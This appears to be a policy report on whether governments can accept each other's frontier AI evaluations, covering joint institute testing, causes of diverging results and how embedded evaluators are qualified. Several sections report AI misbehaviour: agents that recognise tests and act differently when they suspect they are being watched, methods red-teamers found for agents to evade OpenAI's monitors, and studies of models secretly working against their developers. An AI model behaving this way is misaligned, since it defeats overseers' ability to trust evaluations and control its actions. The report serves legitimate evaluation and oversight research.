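The AI Act does provide for legal recognition of foreign assessors for certain high-risk uses of AI. Some medical and biometric systems, for example, must be assessed by an outside body before sale. Article 39 allows assessors from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do this work, and one of the Act's recitals tells the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for it. Frontier models fall outside this system because the Act requires no certificate for them.

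### Britain's institute and its agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute has one of the largest government testing teams but almost no legal power. It is not a regulator and doesn't declare models safe. It publishes some of its findings, often without naming the models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models.

The British institute's closest partner has been the American centre. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding with plans to develop a common approach to testing, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. That autumn and winter the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain also signed cooperation agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024.

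None of these agreements provides for one side's test to count as the other's, or guarantees access to models. The British institute gets access to a model from its developer, so when the US government asked two companies to hold back their models in September 2026, Britain had no right to access under the agreements.

Governments have reasons not to formally promise to accept each other's findings. A British test and an American test of the same model can catch different problems, and staff who have worked together can resolve a puzzling result with a phone call. A formal promise might end the second test while the methods are still immature. But under the current arrangement, developers have to arrange access twice, and countries without an institute of comparable size get neither the tests nor, in many cases, the results.

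### Singapore's crosswalks and the Hiroshima questionnaire

Singapore has done more than most countries to connect national frameworks. In 2022, its government introduced AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems against principles such as fairness, security and transparency. Some checks are technical tests, and others are reviews of whether the company follows a certain process and can document it.

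In October 2023, Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and the American AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. A Singaporean bank that has recorded who oversees its loan-approval system can look up the corresponding American recommendation and reuse the record. Singapore later published a similar mapping to ISO/IEC 42001.

The bank saves some time, but no authority has accepted anything, because the American framework is itself voluntary and there was no official approval to grant. A crosswalk also matches topics more easily than thresholds. Two frameworks may both include "robustness testing" while one company runs ten tests and another runs ten thousand. Since AI Verify began as a tool for companies that use AI, its mappings are of little use for judging whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack.

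Crosswalks, which map one framework's requirements to another's, are still a useful step toward recognition. A similar comparison preceded the 2004 transatlantic agreement on marine equipment, but those rules were already aligned. Officials who compare two AI frameworks may find that the requirements differ, or that neither framework is precise enough to compare.

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework lets readers compare companies through a common questionnaire. It accompanies a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 agreed on in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. It includes questions about how a company identifies risks, tests its models, secures them and handles incidents. That spring, the OECD published answers from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

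The questionnaire lets governments compare developers' answers side by side, and lets a developer write one report for many audiences. National authorities have not agreed to accept it in place of their own, though doing so would spare companies a good deal of paperwork. The answers would be a poor substitute for a test. They are closest to what ISO/IEC calls a manufacturer's declaration, except that the company does not declare that it has met any requirement. The answers can show that a developer says it tests for biological risks, but not what those tests found.

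### China's rules and the talks with Washington

China has the most explicit pass marks. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, describes the assessment. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. An assessor draws 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

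Under China's rules, a provider can test its model itself or hire an assessor, and local regulators run their own checks. A foreign laboratory could in principle follow the same procedure, which sets a fixed number of questions and a pass mark, unlike most Western evaluations. But many of the 31 risks it covers concern content that the Chinese state forbids, including political speech. A European government has no use for a certificate that a model avoids such content, and China has no reason to let a European laboratory judge whether it does so. The rules contain no procedure for accepting foreign results.

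The United States and China, the two biggest AI powers, have not discussed accepting each other's frontier AI evaluations in their talks. The Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

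The incident channel is the most concrete of these results. One government could use it to warn the other about a model that had escaped its operators' control. Estonia's experience with its identity cards, when a warning circulated in Europe without naming the faulty chip, suggests that the two governments would first have to agree on what a warning must contain.

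## Would two evaluators reach the same finding about one model?

Before a government accepts a foreign evaluation in place of its own, it will want to know whether its own evaluators would have found the same thing. The best evidence comes from the international network of AI institutes, whose members have tested models together since 2024. In the most direct comparison so far, institutes in Singapore and South Korea ranked three models in the same order for safety, but their figures for how often the better two behaved safely differed by about 20 points.

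### Four rounds of joint testing

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes knew that two of them would be easy for the model. They wanted to learn about running tests together, and the results for Llama mattered little.

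The second round tested whether models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and presented it in Paris in February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It took place in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Nine of the network's ten members took part in each of these two rounds, and the United States is not listed as a participant in either.

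Singapore and South Korea ran the fourth exercise on their own and reported the first results in January 2026.

| Round | Participants | Models | Tasks | Where results diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Reading scores from 73 to 83, depending on prompting |
| Early 2025 | Nine members | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Human and automated graders disagreed on up to 19% of answers |
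| Mid-2025 | Nine members | Two unnamed models in each of two strands | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges | Graders disagreed on up to 41% of tasks; the choice of hacking benchmark mattered most |
| January 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | Office, customer-service and personal tasks involving sensitive data | Same ranking, very different scores |

The middle two rounds are weaker evidence about whether evaluators agree, because the institutes mostly divided the work. Singapore ran the main language tests, and the others translated the questions and graded the answers.

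The 2026 exercise comes closer to a real comparison. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain that the two institutes agreed on the scenarios and grading criteria, then each built its own test environment to find out whether that affected the findings. For example, an agent might have to prepare for a new employee's arrival using a colleague's files without passing on anything private. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times for each model.

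Singapore found that the three models handled data entirely safely in 57%, 36% and 14% of runs, while South Korea found 35%, 14% and 3%. The best model was both safe and fully correct in 39% of runs in Singapore and 8% in South Korea, an even wider gap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the differences to the set-ups, including the software that connects a model to its tools.

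### Where the differences come from

Two evaluators may test slightly different versions of a model, or test it under different settings. Companies that host a downloadable model sometimes compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can take in, and either can change what it can do. Evaluators also choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a set of hacking challenges by about 39%. The increase had much less effect on a second model, possibly because other settings limited that model's randomness. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because providers process requests in batches.

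The choice of tasks can matter more than any setting. In the hacking strand, one model solved about 68% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark and about 11% of those in Cybench, which is harder. Both consist of puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, so two evaluators could each report on "hacking challenges" and give opposite impressions of the same model. Tasks also contain mistakes. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

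Differences in elicitation produced the clearest disagreement of 2024. On the reading test, Llama scored 73.3 when the British institute gave it brief instructions and no examples. It scored 77.5 when Singapore added four worked examples, and 82.7 when the American institute told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The British and American teams reported margins of error of less than half a point. Those margins covered only chance variation within one team's method, so a reader could not use them to predict what another team's method would find.

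An agent's score depends partly on its tools and computing budget. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of words, that an agent may use. In the 2025 hacking tests, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, and later British research on cyber tasks found higher success rates with bigger budgets. Faults in the test setup can also lower a score. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or timeouts in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults probably made both models look somewhat weaker than they were.

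Limits of this kind also affected the exercise between Singapore and South Korea. Both institutes stopped any run that took too many steps and left it out of the scores. For the weakest model, this happened in 13 of 110 runs in Singapore and 41 of 110 in South Korea. The institutes also simulated the human user differently. In South Korea, the agent had to call the simulated user as a tool, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user automatically.

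A model's score depends partly on how the evaluator grades its answers. On the 2024 maths test, Singapore first reported 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%, although they had used the same worked examples. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the gap to how long an answer the model could write and how the software picked the final number out of it. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2% and Britain's was 94.8%, so the gap between the highest and lowest results shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6.

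Responses to harmful requests are harder to grade than arithmetic, where the right answer is not in dispute. Evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt from someone who had a lock of a named person's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test. Such answers, with a warning followed by harmful content, were the most common cause of disagreement. The problem was worse with agents, where one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Human graders in the 2025 round also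 disagreed with each other about whether an agent could properly send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

The number of runs matters because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Across ten attempts, about half of the Intercode tasks had mixed results (49% for one model and 57% for the other). An evaluator who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds will therefore report a much higher score than one who averages the attempts. The higher score is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying. Running more than about five attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty.

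Language can change the result too. In the second round, safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, though privacy safeguards did worse in English. In the third round, one of the two models tested on fraud and data leaks behaved most safely in English, and the other did better in French than in English. An evaluator who tests only in English can't assume that the result is either the best or the worst case across languages.

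Two evaluators can agree on a model's score and still reach different verdicts if they apply different thresholds. A modest difference in scores can also produce opposite verdicts when the scores fall on either side of a fixed threshold.

### When 34 out of 50 meets 22 out of 50

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. Two evaluators each draw 50 tasks at random from the same large pool. One records 34 successes (68%) and the other 22 (44%), so only the first evaluator's result triggers the safeguards.

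Luck could explain some of the gap, since one evaluator may have drawn easier tasks. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.096

The 24-point gap is about 2.5 times the standard error of 9.6 points. If the two evaluators' methods were equivalent, a gap that large would occur slightly more than 1% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely cause, and somebody should check whether their settings, tools or grading differed.

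The first evaluator's verdict is better supported than the second's, however. The first evaluator's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, entirely above the threshold. The second's runs from about 30% to 58%, which includes the threshold, so that evaluator hasn't shown that the model is below it. Using 200 tasks each would halve the standard error of the gap between their scores. Repeating the same 50 tasks would help less, because it reduces the effect of chance on the model's answers but not on which tasks each evaluator drew.

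We can't tell from the arithmetic which evaluator is right. If the first gave the agent a larger budget, both scores are accurate, and the higher one is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do. But the first evaluator's agent may have cheated, for example by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. To find out, the evaluators would have to read the records of both sets of runs, as the three institutes did with the maths test. The institutes could easily share everything because the test covered school maths and the model was public, but records of a model attempting a cyberattack are more sensitive.

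The real figures from Singapore and South Korea would have led to a similar result. If agents had to handle data safely in at least half of their runs to pass, the best model would have passed in Singapore, with 57%, and failed in South Korea, with 35%. A company choosing between the three models would still have picked the same one from either report.

### When both evaluators are wrong

If Singapore's software had also misread answers in Washington and London, all three institutes might have reported about 90% on the maths test, and nobody would have looked for a fault. Agreement between evaluators shows that a result is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the result is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to.

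*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes reproducibility from validity. A result is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. It has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method, and external validity if it also predicts what the model will do elsewhere. The paper gives the example of Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Anyone could have repeated those tests and confirmed the result, but it was a poor guide to the danger the model posed because users could cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

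In the 2025 agent tests, two models sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English. Canadian graders concluded that the models were often just less able to use the tools that the harmful task required when working in Farsi. They would start the task in both languages but finish it only in English. The graders expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Singapore and South Korea later tried to avoid mistaking inability for safety by not counting a safety condition if the agent never got far enough to break it. This removed 82% of the conditions for the weakest model in South Korea's runs.

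Good benchmark scores may also fail to predict useful work. Suppose two models score almost the same on an index of benchmark results, but one does much worse when a company tries both on its own tasks and grades the work by hand. Both measurements could be correct, and another company might find a different gap. But someone who had seen only the index would have expected almost no gap, and a second laboratory that recalculated the index would have confirmed that expectation.

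*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. Evaluators also have no reference value for how much a new model would help a criminal, whereas a chemical laboratory in a proficiency test can compare its answer with one.

### Models that notice the test

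A test is also less valid if the model can tell that it is being tested. In the 2025 round, an agent told to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number did so, but remarked that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. Graders found at least seven instances like this in the English tests. The materials made it easy to guess that the tasks were tests, with phone numbers like 123-45678-9 and websites hosted on the tester's own computer.

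In 2026, Singapore and South Korea used realistic names, email addresses and tools in their tests. Singapore's institute thought this made the results more reliable, but Baek and colleagues still found some agents behaving as if they were in a simulation.

An agent that believes a task is pretend may do something it would refuse to do in real use, so the test exaggerates the danger. An agent that suspects it is being watched may instead behave better than usual. Two evaluators could therefore disagree because one built a more convincing test, or agree because the model recognized both tests.

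Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the network now advises them to report any they find. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that.

### What the institutes have agreed on

The network's members discussed these problems in San Diego in December 2025 and published their areas of consensus in February 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what an evaluation is for and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the evaluation. They also agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for instance by reviewing what the model did, and include estimates of uncertainty. NIST, the parent agency of the American testing centre,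 described the consensus as "preliminary".

Members hadn't settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what to disclose, what to do first when money is short, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that turns much of the consensus into instructions. Evaluators should record the model's version, its provider and every relevant setting, keep full logs, and report standard errors or confidence intervals. If they use an AI judge, they should compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

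The guidance also addresses the kind of disagreement that arose over the reading test. Evaluators who compare models should always grade answers the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. The guidance suggests dividing the tasks into three sets so that evaluators don't tune their prompts to the questions they will report on. They explore with a handful of tasks, refine their method on perhaps 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the remainder for the final score. Two careful evaluators could follow this guidance and still choose different prompts, but a reader could then see that they had.

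The larger limitation is that the guidance covers only existing automated tests that mostly measure what a model knows or can answer. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. These are probably the tests that matter most to a government worried about frontier models. According to the guidance, many of its practices also suit tests of agents, and AISI reports that agents will get particular attention in the network's next round of work.

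The guidance settles few of the open questions. It mentions threat models as one way to justify the choice of a benchmark but doesn't require them, and it describes priorities for evaluators with few resources as still open. Individual members have published their own views. France's institute advises starting from the decision that the evaluation will inform, and running less resource-intensive tests first to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It favours flexible report templates.

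The Canadian post also shows why every report should include uncertainty estimates. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the network in one respect. Developers of the most powerful models who follow the Code must show that their evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity.

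### How long a finding lasts

A finding applies to the model, tools and methods that the evaluator used, and all three change. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute thought the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It suggested testing again after a significant change to a released system, such as a model update, a connection to web search or an option for customers to retrain the model. It also suggested retesting after advances made by outsiders, such as better software for running agents or a new way round the safeguards.

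The second kind is harder for a regulator to track, because the developer may have changed nothing. Suppose an evaluator in Japan finds in March that a model can't complete a certain cyberattack, and in June a researcher in Canada publishes an agent program that lets it do so. The March report would still be accurate about the March test, but a foreign government that relied on it in July would be mistaken about what the model can do.

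Evidence that a model can do something dangerous should stay valid longer than evidence that it can't. Once an evaluator has properly shown that a model can complete an attack, better software won't make the finding untrue. The developer can still change the model or add safeguards, but that won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Findings about safeguards are probably the least durable, since one new trick can defeat a refusal that held up through weeks of testing. Tests can also become less reliable over time. If benchmark questions appear online, developers may include them in the training data for later models, perhaps by accident, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Canada's institute suggests that impartial evaluators keep a large share of their questions private. That protects the test, but a second evaluator can't repeat it without access to those questions.

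Retesting also takes time. In 2024 the British institute expected its automated checks to take one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, and its most thorough evaluations to need several weeks of testing. A recognising government therefore can't assume a new evaluation will be ready whenever a developer adds a tool. A fixed expiry date would not help much, because a report can be out of date long before it expires.

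## Who could vouch for the evaluators of frontier models?

A government that relies on a foreign evaluation must trust the people who carried it out, and must do so again each time the model changes enough to need a new test. Accreditation bodies vouch for chemistry laboratories. The nearest equivalent in AI is accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, but it covers only auditors of management procedures, who may not know how to get a model to attempt a cyberattack. So far, developers have mostly decided which outsiders are qualified.

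### Who evaluates frontier models now

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | The fullest | Developer, within disclosure laws |
| American and British government institutes | Government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Often unreleased models, some with fewer safeguards | Mostly the government |
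| Non-profits such as METR | Developer | Mostly donors, in METR's case | From public models to employee-like access | Evaluator, after the developer's redactions |
| Commercial firms such as Accenture | Developer | Developer | Set by contract | Set by contract |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overlooks evaluations by government institutes when it criticizes safety claims for resting "entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors".

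METR, an American non-profit, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This makes it less dependent on fees from the companies it examines, though it still depends on them for access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including the ways a test can go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic both wrote them and decides which evaluators meet them.

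Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new commercial auditing service that combines SOC 2, an established accountants' examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular retesting suits products that change quickly. But the service is for businesses that want to know whether an agent is safe to use, and a government worried about biological weapons needs to know something different.

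### The promises of September 2026

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said he would welcome outside evaluators inside his company, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026).

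These evaluators are called "embedded" because they work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. They could learn, for example, that managers had overruled a warning, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September asks for less, because it doesn't require their external auditors to be embedded. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells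 accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

On 18 September, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the evaluations and concedes that pooled or government money would be better, but says neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

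In October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. But it can make them redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will place six people within OpenAI for four months, mainly to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The other two evaluators are Transluce, a research group,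 and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

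Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI grants the access each assessment needs rather than employee-level access. Goodfire's role is also closer to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

### Five conditions for credible evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, sets out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation.

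1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and their payment doesn't depend on what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
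4. The company can't retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding is secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because it has other significant business with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to meet the second by working with several organisations. The fourth is hard to judge until an evaluator's findings embarrass the company hosting it. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to meeting the fifth than OpenAI's first agreements do.

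The third condition leaves much room for interpretation. A developer could describe most of what an evaluator sees as intellectual property, and the letter doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over redactions. But it calls for conditions like these to become standardised and enforceable, and points to AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations that METR and others have begun to use.

### Access without evidence

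*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, warns against treating evaluators' new access as an achievement in itself, and asks how to make sure the results are useful. Evaluators with access still have to choose a good question and test it soundly, and outsiders have to be able to judge the answer. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

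An evaluator may be unable to publish much of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

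A foreign government that reads the report therefore learns what METR thinks but can't check most of the reasoning. A buyer who relies on a Common Criteria certificate is in much the same position, because the laboratory's technical report is confidential, but a government body has at least reviewed that report.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

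Some findings require less trust in the evaluator than others. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run of its most capable models. OpenAI's engineers could confirm that a monitor was missing once someone pointed it out, whereas an estimate of how much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the estimator's judgement.

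### Four ways to qualify an evaluator

A government could rely less on developers' choices of evaluator by having somebody else decide who is competent. The main proposals differ on whether to approve firms, individuals or the audits themselves.

| Proposal | Who approves evaluators | Main criteria | Who pays | Sanction the design would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | A new federal body | Minimum benchmarks for auditing firms | Developers, through an opt-in fee | The clearinghouse stops assigning work |
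| Britain's roadmap | Eventually, a professional body | Individuals' skills and ethics | Customers, with some public money for innovation | The professional body strikes a person off |
| Licensed verification organisations | A state | No direct business ties to the developer | Customers in a market | The state withdraws the licence |
| AVERI's audit levels | No designated body | Depth of access and scrutiny | Any payer | Readers give a shallow audit less weight |

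The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a clearinghouse that accredits auditing firms, collects the fee from the developer and assigns an auditor to each audit. This proposal has the best evidence behind it because it resembles the reform that worked in Gujarat. Its weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expected a strict auditor could decline to join.

The clearinghouse also has a political problem. The memo predicts that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies and increase partisan influence on them, so it proposes leaving the audits to private firms under government oversight. A foreign government might still ask whether an administration could remove a firm from the list for an inconvenient finding.

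The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) leaned towards certifying or registering individual professionals. The government thought it too early to accredit firms, because accreditation needs settled standards. It proposed a consortium to write a code of ethics, a skills framework and terms for access to information, and announced an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap covers the whole economy, including people who check recruitment tools for bias, so a certificate under it might reveal little about a person's ability to test a frontier model. Certifying individuals also doesn't address conflicts of interest that arise from who pays their employer.

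American proposals for independent verification organisations rely on licences. In a draft law described by Airia, a software vendor, state-licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would prove compliance, so auditors could apply different standards. It also protects auditors from civil liability for their conclusions, to encourage firms to enter the market.

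That protection is hard to defend after the PIP case, in which patients sued the certifier. The open letter asks for a narrower protection, a reasonable one against retaliatory lawsuits by the company under evaluation. Injured members of the public could still sue.

AVERI, a research institute led by OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage, has concentrated on what an audit should involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The audit would cover a company's security, internal use of its models and safety decisions as well as its released products. These levels would help a foreign government distinguish a two-week review from a year-long audit inside the company. They describe how much assurance an audit can provide,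 but someone else would still have to confirm that the auditor was competent.

Approving an evaluator doesn't determine what happens when a developer fails an evaluation. The White House accord leaves that decision to the developer's own board. None of the four proposals would by itself keep a dangerous model off the market, which is a job for a regulator.

### Too few people for the job

In 2024 *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from NTIA, the US government's telecoms and information agency, cited Anthropic's comment that people skilled at attacking models to find their flaws worked mostly inside private AI companies. The shortage of outside experts probably persists, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to the same outside evaluator, METR. Strict accreditation could make the shortage worse by shutting out small research groups.

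Proponents reply that demand will create supply. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* for building capacity in a market that rewards rigour, before a crisis forces hasty measures. The money from Accenture, Anthropic and METR's funders suggests that some of this is happening. But few people have worked on frontier models, funding can't quickly change that, and those best able to evaluate the models now may come straight from the developers. Desai's suggestion of mixed teams is more practical in the short run. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to test a company's controls and evidence, so neither group would have to learn all of the other's work.

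### Standards before the science

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but accountants check a company's books against rules that their profession has agreed on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise notes that there is little agreement on the key AI risks and how they might arise.

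One answer is to approve methods provisionally. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. The fund's assessors would need a record of testing models and strong internal security. Another answer is to standardise conduct first, as the open letter does, since evaluators can disclose conflicts of interest and keep complete records without agreeing on how to measure deception.

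That would be a reasonable first stage of accreditation, though it would show only that an evaluator is honest and careful, not that its tests work. Cotra's own remedy is for companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can challenge it. Anthropic's redactions show how far this can conflict with commercial secrecy.

### Capture by the developers

The NTIA report also cites a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, that developers may avoid hiring rigorous auditors. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

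Embedding raises the risk of capture because evaluators spend months beside the staff they assess and need the company's goodwill to come back. Evaluators may also be tempted to sell to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a sale would have ended its independence.

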